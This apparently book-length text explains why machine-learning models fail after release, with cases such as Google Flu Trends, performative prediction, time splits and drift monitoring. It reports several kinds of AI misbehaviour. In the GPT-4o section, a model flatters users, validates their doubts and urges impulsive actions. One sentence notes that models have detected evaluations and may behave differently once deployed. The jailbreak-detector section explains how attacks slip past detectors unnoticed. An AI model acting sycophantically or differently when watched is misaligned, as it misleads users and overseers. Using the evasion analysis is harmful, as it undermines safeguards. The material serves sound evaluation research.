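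A model can also fail often on an uncommon subject without raising its average failure rate much. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, or about 50 million a day at June 2025 volume. A random test set of 1,000 messages would contain about 19 of them. If the model handled all 19 well, its failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 15%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

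### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

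OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the combined model before release. It generally scored well on prepared test sets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, where a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the test scores and A/B results more weight than the expert testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

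OpenAI also wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year before and had not made a primary focus, but it gave no figure. The usage study does not show an obvious rise in the share of such messages. Practical guidance, which includes health and self-care, stayed at about 29%, and the 1.9% for relationships is an average over the whole period, so it cannot show a trend. But the total number of messages grew almost sixfold, so the number seeking personal advice could have risen as OpenAI described even if the mix within private use hardly changed.

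The failure, though, came from a change to the model that week rather than from users. The A/B test drew its cases from current users doing whatever they currently did, which most tests before release fail to do. It failed because it scored the answers by whether people liked them, and people often like agreement. A user presses thumbs-up within seconds, but may need months to find out that quitting a job was a mistake. The growth in personal use made this error more harmful, since excessive praise for a plan to stop taking medication might do much more damage than excessive praise for a draft email.

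More test users would not have helped, because the release process had no step for judging whether the model's encouragement was harmful. Suppose 2% of conversations concern a serious personal decision, and the update doubles the share of these in which the model gives harmful encouragement, from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 2,400 such conversations with each version, or about 120,000 conversations of all kinds. That is a small number for a product that had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but a person or another model would still have to read and judge the 2,400 conversations from each version.

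Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes the lack of a sycophancy test as a sign that OpenAI released the update prematurely, given the company's promises of "rigorous measurement". That seems fair, because OpenAI's own staff were already discussing sycophancy, and testing for this known hazard did not require predicting how people's habits would change. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. These should catch the same fault again, but they will help less with new problems that arise from personal use.

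### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google started Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also publishes this share, but one to two weeks later. According to *Social media*, a review of outbreak surveillance, Google's engineers built the model by comparing 50 million common queries with the CDC's past figures and keeping the 45 that matched best. Early reports put the model's accuracy at 97%.

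Google Flu Trends then failed twice. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and that in the winter of 2012–13 it greatly overestimated flu levels and placed the peak three weeks too late. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the estimates were more than double the CDC's. Lazer, a political scientist who investigated the failure, says the estimate at that winter's peak was 130% too high, or 2.3 times the true value. Google recalibrated the model after each failure.

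News coverage is an obvious possible cause, because people who read about a bad flu season may search for flu without being ill. This happened later, during the COVID-19 pandemic. *United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19* reports that searches for flu rose together with news about COVID-19, and that the CDC's reports of flu-like illness showed no matching peak. Forecasts of search volume were inaccurate for six weeks, including the week when searches peaked.

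News coverage of flu comes and goes, but Flu Trends had overestimated flu by wide margins for three years. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) therefore thought Google's own changes to its search engine were a more likely cause. The company had begun to suggest further searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Someone who entered "fever" might now see flu among the results and search for that next. These changes may well have made the search engine more useful, but they also meant that the same number of sick people produced more flu searches.

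The model had no way to allow for this. It related the share of doctor visits I to the share of searches Q by

log[I / (1 − I)] = a + b·log[Q / (1 − Q)],

with a and b fitted to past data. When both shares are small and b is close to 1, the estimate rises in proportion to the searches. If search suggestions and news lead people to search for flu 2.3 times as often as before, the estimate becomes 2.3 times as high without a single additional patient. This is concept drift, since the same volume of searches now corresponds to less flu.

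Lazer and colleagues also blamed "big data hubris", the assumption that a large quantity of data can replace traditional data collection. With 50 million queries to choose from and only a few winters to match, some queries will fit the flu curve just because they are popular in winter. That might also explain the miss in 2009, when the first pandemic wave came in spring. The fault was present from the start, so it should not count as drift, although it took an unusual year to expose it.

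Flu Trends only partly fits the idea that people change their behaviour because a system exists. The search engine changed people's searches, and Flu Trends depended on it. The search engine was therefore part of the flu model's deployment environment. The same company ran both, but it redesigned the search engine for other purposes, and the people who improved the search suggestions had no particular reason to think about flu statistics.

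Flu Trends' errors were unusually easy to correct because the CDC's figures arrived only about two weeks later. Suppose this week's estimate is 2.3 times too high, and the CDC's latest figures show that the estimate from two weeks ago was 2.2 times too high. Dividing this week's estimate by 2.2 leaves it about 5% too high. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Flu Trends with the CDC's delayed figures and continually recalibrating it would have done substantially better than either source alone. This works when the distortion changes slowly, like the one from search suggestions. If alarming news inflated the estimate for a single week, the correction would arrive two weeks late and spoil an estimate that had already recovered. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

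### Models that change their own data

Sometimes a model's predictions change what happens. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) gave a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of inputs and correct answers once that model is in use. In ordinary machine learning, D is the same for every θ. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), contrasts data that are "fixed and external to the prediction problem" with data that depend on the model.

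A hypothetical music service predicts how many plays, in thousands, a new song will get in a week, and promotes songs more heavily the more plays it expects. To keep the mathematics simple, the model predicts the same number, θ, for every new song, and songs then get 10 + 0.5θ plays on average. The service starts at θ = 0, with no promotion, and refits the model to the latest data each round.

| Round | Prediction in use | Average plays that result | Error |
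|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Every new model passes its held-out test. The prediction of 10, for example, is exactly the average of the data from round 0, including any part that the developers set aside. But once the service uses that prediction, songs get 15 plays. The release causes the entire error, so no test on data from before the release can reveal it, however large the dataset.

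In this example, the service could have used fewer rounds. Two rounds are enough to show that ten more predicted plays bring five more real ones, and the service could then solve θ = 10 + 0.5θ to get 20. This assumes that the response is linear and that nothing else changed between the two rounds, such as the season or the quality of the songs. In most real cases, as *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes, developers do not know how D depends on θ. They see D(θ) only for models they have released.

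Perdomo and colleagues call the repeated refitting "repeated risk minimization". The point where it comes to rest, here 20, is performatively stable, which means that the model is the best one for the data that it brings about itself:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)),

where Risk is the average loss of the first argument on data from the second. A developer who refits a stable model gets the same model back.

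Whether refitting settles depends on how strongly people respond to the predictions. If the average is a + bθ, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by b, so the process settles when b lies between −1 and 1. With b = 1.5, the predictions go 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing until there are no more listeners for promotion to reach. A negative b means that people respond to a higher prediction in a way that lowers the outcome. Suppose a traffic app forecasts the delay on a bridge in minutes, and drivers avoid the bridge when the forecast is high, so that the actual delay is 10 − θ. If the app forecasts 0, the delay is 10 minutes. The app then forecasts 10, and there is no delay. Refitting to the latest day keeps the forecast alternating between 0 and 10, even though a forecast of 5 would be correct every day.

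The general theorem has the same form. It requires a loss that is smooth and strongly convex, meaning roughly that its slope changes gradually and that it curves upward everywhere. It also requires that D be ε-sensitive. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) explains this as the idea that similar models lead to similar data, with ε as the limit on how much the data can shift for a given change in the model. Refitting then settles if

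ε < γ/β,

where γ measures how sharply the loss curves and β how fast its slope changes. For squared error the two are equal, so ε must be below 1. In the music example it is 0.5. If any of these conditions fails, Perdomo and colleagues show, refitting may never settle.

Updating a model less abruptly helps it stabilise. If the traffic app averages over all past days instead of using only the latest, it forecasts 0, then 10, then 5, and stays there. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves more generally that, for any distribution map, a method of step-by-step updating reaches stability if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. For some maps no single model is stable, so stability can only mean a random choice among several. Developers of a system that people respond to therefore have some reason to prefer small updates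 based on a long history, although a long history is a disadvantage when the world is also changing for other reasons.

A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Suppose that heavily promoted songs are harder to predict, because some become hits and others annoy people, and let the variance of the plays be 2θ. The average squared error of the model in use is then

(10 − 0.5θ)² + 2θ.

At the stable point of 20, the prediction is right on average, and the squared error is 0 + 40 = 40. A prediction of 16 is too low by 2 on average, but its squared error is 4 + 32 = 36, the lowest possible. A model that achieves this minimum is called performatively optimal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such a model need not be the best one for the data that results from deploying it.

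Ordinary testing leads developers away from predicting 16. When the model predicts 16 plays, songs get 18 on average, so a developer who refits it will change the prediction to 18. On the held-out data, this cuts the squared error from 36 to 32. After release, songs get 19 plays on average with a variance of 36, so the squared error is 1 + 36 = 37. The developer measured the improvement on the held-out data correctly, but the service now has a larger error than it did before the refit.

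Accuracy may not be what people want from a system that influences the outcomes it predicts. A lender that charges higher interest to customers it expects to default will push some of them into default. Its model could be stable and accurate partly because the higher interest causes some of the defaults it predicts. To notice this, the lender would have to compare outcomes under different lending policies, because the model's error rate would look fine.

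### Attackers

The loan applicants who bought Oxford shoes changed their inputs to get a better decision. Researchers call this strategic classification, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of their theory. Attackers also change their inputs in response to a model, but they look specifically for its mistakes. Ordinary drift seldom reaches the worst case given by the total variation bound in the first section because, unlike attackers, it has no tendency to favor the inputs that a model gets wrong. If one method gets past a detector and spreads until it accounts for 30% of all attacks, the detector misses at least 30% of attacks, even if it still recognizes every older method.

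*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a jailbreak detector works as user behaviour changes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Many companies could screen for jailbreaks with a separate, smaller model, which is much cheaper to retrain than the chatbot. Piet and colleagues collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's prompts and tested it on the rest.

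At first the detector missed 0.2% of the attacks. Nine months later it missed 5.5%, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts. Piet and colleagues assume that whether a given prompt is an attack never changes, so in the terms used here the drift is in the inputs, although they call it concept drift.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week. Paying people to label every prompt is too expensive, so each week's version of the detector labelled the new prompts. The researchers added these prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and trained the next version on all the data so far. For comparison, they also retrained the detector with the true labels.

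| Training | Attacks missed, 1% of harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed, 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with true labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A model can keep up with gradual change by retraining on its own answers. In a simplified example, every attack has a position on a line, and a detector recognizes any attack within a distance of 1 from one in its training data. If attacks start at 0 and move by 0.3 a month, a detector that is never retrained still recognizes them after three months, at 0.9, but misses them after four, at 1.2. A detector that retrains every month labels the attacks at 0.3 correctly, adds them to its training data, and can then recognize attacks up to 1.3. It can keep detecting the attacks indefinitely as long as each step is short.

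If jailbreak attacks change abruptly, the detector classifies the new ones as harmless. It then trains on that label and becomes more confident in the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two types of automatically generated attack that were absent from their data. Counting only the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of one type and 10% of the other, compared with 99.7% of the attacks in the main test. A slower method, which judges a suspicious prompt by what it makes a language model do rather than by its wording, caught 79% and 51%. This method was less accurate on familiar attacks but did not get worse over the ten months, since a jailbreak's purpose stays the same when its form changes.

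Retraining the detector on its own labels was also unreliable for familiar attacks. When the detector started with one week of labeled data instead of a month, it could no longer reach the 0.1% threshold. With 1% of harmless prompts flagged, it missed 2.5% of attacks if it retrained weekly and 3.7% if it retrained every two months, compared with 2.0% if it never retrained. Retraining on true labels kept the miss rate at 0.2% or 0.3%. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, and in the main experiment the result without retraining was uncertain by about 2 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The general pattern makes sense, however, because a detector that mislabels attacks at the start will learn the same errors when it retrains on those labels.

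The slow drift that all this depends on may partly come from how Piet and colleagues built the data. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are variations on just 76 attacks from a website where users voted on them. To imitate real use, the researchers drew ten attacks for each day, half the time favoring those with the most votes in total and half the time those gaining votes. Vote totals accumulate, so a popular attack leaves such a sample slowly even if real attackers have moved on. The 76 attacks are also far fewer independent examples than 3,900 prompts, as with the digits from 500 writers.

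Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The drift in their data comes from people trying to get past the chatbots' own safety training, so it probably understates the drift a detector would face if people were trying to get past it too. An attacker who can try repeatedly has much better odds than the average for a single attempt. If each attempt has an independent 5.5% chance of going unnoticed, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 68%. At 0.3% per attempt, it is 6%. A successful attacker can then share the attack, and anyone who copies it has a close to 100% chance of getting through.

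The company that runs the detector may not notice that more attacks are getting through. Suppose the detector screens a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks, and flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts, producing about 999 false alarms a day. When it is new, it catches 998 attacks and misses two. Nine months later, it catches 945 and misses 55. Missed attacks have risen more than twentyfold, but the total number of alarms has fallen by less than 3% and about half are still correct, so staff who check every alarm would notice almost no change.

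## What tests can still say about later performance

Piet and colleagues could see the jailbreak detector's miss rate grow because they trained it on the first month's prompts and tested it on later ones. If they had split all the prompts at random into training and test sets, the training data would have contained attacks from every month of the test, and the detector would probably have seemed reliable throughout.

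Testing on a random split overstates how well a model will perform after release. Shuffling hides drift, and it also puts related cases in both the training and test data. Suppose a gang makes 100 fraudulent payments by one new method in a single week, and a bank randomly sets aside 20% of its payments to test its fraud filter. About 80 of the gang's payments end up in the training data, so the other 20 only test whether the filter recognizes a method it has already learned. After release, the first payments by each new method will reach the filter before it has trained on any examples. If the filter catches 95% of frauds by familiar methods and 60% by new ones, and half of next year's frauds use new methods, it will catch 77.5% of them, compared with 95% in the random-split test.

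Sometimes a random split is right. *Beyond IID* (2026), which presents a benchmark for models of tabular data (data in rows and columns), gives the example of an investigator looking for fraud among past transactions. These come from the same period as the labeled transactions, so a random split matches the task, and a time split would underestimate the model's performance. A colleague who wants to block new fraud needs a time split, even with the same data.

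### Time splits and the ranking of models

In a time split, the gap between the training and test cases should match the gap in real use. If a bank needs three months to find out which payments were fraudulent and then keeps a filter for a year, its test cases should be three to fifteen months later than the last training case. Testing only on the week after the last training case would overstate how well the filter will perform in use.

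Many public datasets lack the dates needed for a time split. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from popular tabular benchmarks. Fifty-three may have drifted during collection, but only 15 include these dates. The researchers therefore assembled TabReD, a benchmark of eight dated datasets on subjects such as house prices, loan defaults, grocery deliveries and weather.

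To see whether the type of split matters, the researchers tested four methods on three time splits and three random splits of the same size, training each model from 15 random starting points. The methods were XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees; two simple neural networks; and TabR, which looks up similar training cases to help with each prediction. Scores were generally worse on the time splits, and XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the eight datasets. On random splits, TabR beat the plainer neural network on two datasets and XGBoost on the weather data. In the benchmark's main comparison, which uses a time split, TabR was slightly behind that network on the same two datasets and level with XGBoost on the weather data.

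TabR probably does well on random splits because it can look up a case from the same day as the test case. After release, the most similar case may be old, and its answer may no longer hold. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that looking up similar cases on TabReD often returns outdated ones. Rubachev and colleagues also suspect that noisy columns make truly similar cases harder to find, since their datasets have many more columns than earlier benchmarks.

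However, time splits did not overturn the ranking. Among the 18 methods in the main comparison, XGBoost had the second-best average rank, behind an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several neural networks. Many of the differences between methods were small. For predictions of how long restaurants take to cook an order, the worst method's error was less than 2% above the best method's. A developer who had picked XGBoost because it did well on a random split would have lost little accuracy.

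Later work found that the ranking also depends on how developers choose their validation data, which they use during training to pick settings and decide when to stop. TabReD takes its validation data from the period just before the test. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) still tested on the latest data but drew the validation data at random from everything earlier, which improved average test performance across 11 methods by 2.17%. The main reason seems to be that TabReD reserves the most recent data before the test for validation, so models never train on them. When three of the methods could train right up to the start of the test period, with the validation data unchanged, they improved by 1.62% on average.

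Cai and Ye recommend validating on the oldest data instead. This did as well as random validation, and the results varied much less from run to run. An ensemble of neural networks had the best average rank with random validation, but a tree method called CatBoost had the best when the oldest data was used. Since the choice of validation data can change which method ranks first, small differences in rank are a poor reason to prefer one method. These results don't support random *test* splits, because all the scores came from later data.

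*Beyond IID* seems to contradict this, since it found that time-ordered or grouped validation did better on average than random validation. But it divided the earlier data into eight blocks and validated on each in turn, so most of its models still trained on the latest block.

Its 142 datasets also show that an effect of dataset size can look like an effect of a time split. Tabular foundation models, which developers train in advance on many tables, did worse than older methods on the datasets split by time. But 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, and these models do poorly on large tables. Once the analysis accounted for size, time order made no significant difference to the models' rank.

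### Repeated tests on later periods

A single time split tests one later period, which may be unusually easy or hard. In backtesting, a practice from finance, developers repeat the split at successive dates, and each model trains only on data that would have been available at the time. The bank with eleven years of payments could train on the first five years and test on the sixth, then add one year to the training set for each new test, which would give it six tests.

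Testing over many periods instead of one can change which model looks better. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) predicted daily levels of fine dust at a monitoring station in Elche, Spain. They compared XGBoost, a machine-learning method, with persistence, which forecasts that the level will stay as it is today. When they trained on data from 2017–2022 and tested on 2023, XGBoost's error was 23% to 30% lower than persistence's for every forecast from one to seven days ahead. They then ran 47 monthly tests between 2020 and 2023, retraining each time on all the data so far. In these tests, XGBoost's one-day forecasts were 19% worse than persistence's on average and failed to beat them in 34 of the 47 months. Only its forecasts for five to seven days ahead were clearly better, by 7% to 14%.

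The two set-ups differ in more than the number of tests. The earliest monthly models were trained on only three years of patchy data, against six years for the single split. Averaging monthly percentages also gives quiet months as much weight as dusty ones. Suppose XGBoost's error is 4 against persistence's 2 in a quiet month, and 12 against 20 in a dusty month. XGBoost is then 100% worse in the quiet month and 40% better in the dusty one, which averages to 30% worse, although its total error is 27% lower. A few extreme months can't explain 34 failures out of 47, so the single split probably did overstate XGBoost's short-range performance, but perhaps by less than the averages suggest.

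A backtest also shows how bad the worst period was. Suppose the bank backtests two filters, with these error rates:

| Test year | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 5% | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 11% | 7% |
| 6 | 4% | 6% |
| Average | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Worst | 11% | 7% |

Filter A is better on average and in the latest year, but a bank that could not survive a year at 11% should release filter B. Before deciding, the bank should find out what happened in year 5. Hospitals can investigate this kind of question with the software presented in *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026). The software trains a model on each period, tests it on all the others and displays the scores as a grid, so developers can see whether performance fell gradually or all at once.

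Worst-period scores need large samples. If a filter's true error rate is always 5% and each month's test has 400 cases, the worst of 12 months will typically show an error rate of about 6.8% by chance. With 40,000 cases a month, it will show about 5.2%. Future years can also be worse than any year tested so far. If years are exchangeable, the chance that the next one will be worse than all six in the backtest is 1/7, or about 14%. The chance is higher if performance is steadily declining.

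### Forecasting the next score

After a backtest, developers have a series of scores and need to predict the next one. Benchmarks usually pool cases from all years into one average. Thomas and colleagues compared this average with two other predictors. One was the latest score alone, the same naive forecast as in Elche. The other was Chronos-2, a general-purpose model for forecasting time series.

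The researchers tested 13 open-weight language models, counting six of them twice, with and without written-out reasoning, for a total of 19. The 12 dated datasets cover tasks such as classifying patents, matching legal citations and answering questions about biomedicine. The researchers also used published results for a separate group of 28 models on LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 dated programming problems. The table gives the average error in predicting the next period's score, in percentage points.

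| Prediction | 12 datasets, yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Using the latest score instead of the average cut the error by about a third for yearly scores, a fifth for monthly scores and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench.

How much history to use depends on how fast scores drift and how noisy they are. Suppose a model's true score falls by d points per period, and luck in the choice of questions gives each measured score a standard deviation of s. If developers predict the next true score from the average of the last k measured ones, the expected squared error is

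(d(k + 1)/2)² + s²/k.

The first term grows as older scores enter the average, and the second shrinks as the noise cancels out. With d = 0.5 and s = 1, the squared error is 1.25 for the latest score alone, 1.06 for the last two and 7.66 for the last ten. If the same half-point drift is spread over twelve monthly scores, each just as noisy, the error is smallest when the average covers about ten months. This fits the table, where Chronos-2 hardly improves on the latest yearly score but clearly improves on the latest monthly one. Simple exponential smoothing, an old method that averages past scores with most weight on recent ones, was within 0.04 points of Chronos-2 on the monthly scores.

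Better forecasts of each model's score do not always help developers choose which model to deploy, but for yearly scores they did. Choosing the model with the best latest score, or the best forecast from Chronos-2, found the best model more often than choosing by the past average. It also roughly halved the share of choices that turned out more than two points worse than the best available. In the most extreme case, Wild-Time's task of sorting preprints by subject, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest past average in all 11 test years, but the reasoning version of Qwen3 32B was the best model in ten of them.

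The latest score predicted monthly scores better than the past average did, but choosing models by the latest score gave worse results. If one month's questions are hard, every model's score drops, and a forecast that allows for the drop is more accurate without changing the order of the models. After Thomas and colleagues removed the errors that all models shared, the latest score's advantage in predicting monthly scores fell from 20% to 3%. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23% and improved the monthly choices.

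The models date from 2024 and 2025, while the datasets go back as far as 1999, so most of these "future" periods were already in the past when developers trained the models. The results on the 12 datasets therefore mainly show how test material changes from year to year, and are weaker evidence of how models age after release. LiveCodeBench allows a stricter check, in which the past scores and the score to predict all come from problems dated after each model's training cutoff. Predicting from the latest score still gave a 39% smaller error than predicting from the average of past scores.

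### Stress tests on invented conditions

Backtests replay past conditions, but developers can also create conditions themselves. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to do this. Developers can score subgroups separately, such as patients with different skin types. They can alter all the inputs, for example by adding simulated snow to photographs. They can also alter one detail of a single input and check whether the output changes when it should not. For example, a model that scores sentence similarity should not rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking".

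Accuracy can drop sharply when images are distorted. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly named the object in 75.9% of ordinary test photographs. At the strongest level of each distortion, its accuracy was 60.7% for changed brightness, 19.7% for pixelation, 10.0% for motion blur and 9.1% for altered contrast.

These figures are most useful for setting limits on what a system accepts. A developer who sees 10.0% for motion blur can have the system reject blurred pictures and ask for new ones. The figures are not forecasts, because nobody knows how many future photographs will be blurred, or whether a real shaky camera produces the same blur as the software. Stress tests can also cover a system's surroundings, for example by sending a robotaxi company's remote staff as many requests as its whole fleet would produce in a blackout.

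### Equal scores and different behaviour

Stress tests also exposed a problem with using held-out scores to choose between models. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic, which has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day. The early case counts therefore reveal only this difference. It is 0.2 when β = 0.7 and D = 2, and also when β = 0.3 and D = 10. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

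1 − (1 + ln R)/R, with R = βD,

which is about 5% in the first case (R = 1.4) and 30% in the second (R = 3). No test on the early weeks can separate the two, whether developers split the data at random or by time. Someone has to bring in outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

A neural network has millions of parameters, too many for its training data to determine them all. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting parameters. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was little or no help in predicting its accuracy on distorted ones.

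The same happened with a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten copies of it did about equally well on pictures from familiar types of camera, but their performance differed more on pictures from a type not used in training. A statistical test suggested that the smaller number of these pictures did not explain the larger differences. A hospital that buys a new type of camera could therefore have one of the copies that do worse on its pictures.

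In a more recent example from speech recognition, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech model six times with different seeds. On held-out recordings from the collection used for training, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the best held-out score did worst. The gap is only partly explained by the fact that scores tend to vary more on harder recordings. Relative to the average error, the spread was 4.7% on difficult recordings from the original collection and 18.6% on Common Voice.

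With underspecification, some copies of a model may behave well under the new conditions, but developers cannot pick them out by their held-out scores. A flaw in the training data is a different problem because it misleads every copy in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Because the marks did predict cancer in the data, any well-trained copy would tend to use them, and retraining with another seed would not help.

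Seeds also make it harder to show that one design is better than another, as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues for medical imaging. With a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, two copies of the same ResNet-50 will differ by more than 6.6 points on pixelated images about one time in twenty. If a new design leads by less than that when only one copy of each design is tested, the lead could be luck.

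Developers can train several copies of a model from different random seeds and keep the one that does best in a stress test. This helps with the condition they tested, but accuracy on one distortion was only weakly related to accuracy on another, so the best copy for pixelated images may be only average for blurred ones. More varied training data may help more broadly. When Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled the amount of speech and added more difficult recordings, they greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the seed's influence on how unequally the model performed across groups of speakers. Training for three passes through the smaller collection instead of one did not reduce the seed's influence.

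### Events without precedent

Backtests and forecasts extrapolate from past drift. Sepsis alerts per patient in the 24 hospitals were steady until COVID-19 arrived, so the past average, the latest value and a sophisticated forecast would all have missed the jump that followed. Chronos-2 and the other forecasting methods receive only earlier scores, so they can extend a trend but cannot predict a break that those scores show no sign of. As with the estimates of unseen cases, a longer record would not help predict an event that had never happened before.

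A backtest also replays what people did under an older system, so it leaves out how they would respond to the new one. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when they were being evaluated, so a model may also behave differently after release.

Only a stress test can include an event that has never happened, and somebody has to think of including it. In 2019 a hospital could have taken its old records, removed those of planned operations, doubled the number of feverish patients and counted the sepsis alerts its model would raise. It could have done this without predicting a coronavirus, but it would have needed a reason to try that combination among thousands of others.

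## Detecting change after release and limiting its harm

After release, developers can look for changes they did not foresee. The main obstacle is that labels tend to arrive late. A bank records each payment immediately but may need months to find out which were fraudulent, so in the meantime it has to monitor mostly the payments and the fraud filter's outputs. This limits what even a well-designed monitor can detect.

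Suppose the bank will receive exactly the same payments next year whether or not the correct answers change. The filter will err on 5% of the payments if the correct answers stay the same, and on 95% if every one of them reverses. A monitor without labels receives the same payments and outputs in both cases, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either, even if it uses random numbers. A monitor that raises false alarms in 5% of stable months will therefore raise an alarm in only 5% of the months after the reversal. Neither a larger sample nor a more powerful AI model examining the same payments would help.

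Three labels, on the other hand, would almost settle whether the reversal has happened. If nothing has changed, the chance that the filter is wrong on three randomly chosen payments in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, whereas after the reversal it is 0.95³, or 86%.

A complete reversal is unrealistic, but the argument holds for any part of the inputs, such as one-dollar donations. In practice, concept drift often changes the inputs as well. When thieves test stolen cards with one-dollar donations, the number of these donations rises, and a monitor can detect the increase. Somebody still has to find out whether the extra donations come from fraud or a charity appeal.

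### Tests for changed inputs

A two-sample test calculates how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. Suppose 10% of payments were foreign last year and 10.2% are foreign now. With 1,000 payments from each period, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points, so a difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance. With a million payments from each period, the standard error is 0.04 points, so the same difference is almost five standard errors and the test raises an alarm. But if the filter misclassifies 2% of domestic and 20% of foreign payments, as in the first section, the change raises its error rate by only 0.04 points.

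A large company that tests for any difference will get alarms constantly, because no two months are exactly alike. It can set a minimum size of change that matters, but the right minimum depends on how the change affects errors, which the company can't learn from the inputs alone. Testing many inputs separately causes further false alarms. If a bank tests each of the 200 fields in a payment record at the 5% level, about ten will raise an alarm even when nothing has changed.

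Comparing only the model's outputs reduces the number of tests. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) did this with records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used 91 inputs, such as laboratory results, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They compared its outputs for earlier and later patients with a test called maximum mean discrepancy, which checks whether cases from the same group resemble each other more than cases from different groups do.

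The shift test found no shift when the researchers pooled the whole pandemic period, but with a moving 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, but it did find one when a hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, another heart test. After that change, the model's AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, so a change in how often a hospital orders a test can do more harm than a switch to a new one.

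### Counting errors as labels arrive

When labels do arrive, the bank can track errors directly. A common method is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which comes from factory quality control. It keeps a running total of errors above an allowance k and never lets the total fall below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

where xₜ is the number of errors in period t. The chart raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

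Suppose the bank's investigators check 100 random payments a week. They expect 5 errors and want to know if the number doubles to 10, so they choose k = 7 and h = 8.

| Week | Errors | Running total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
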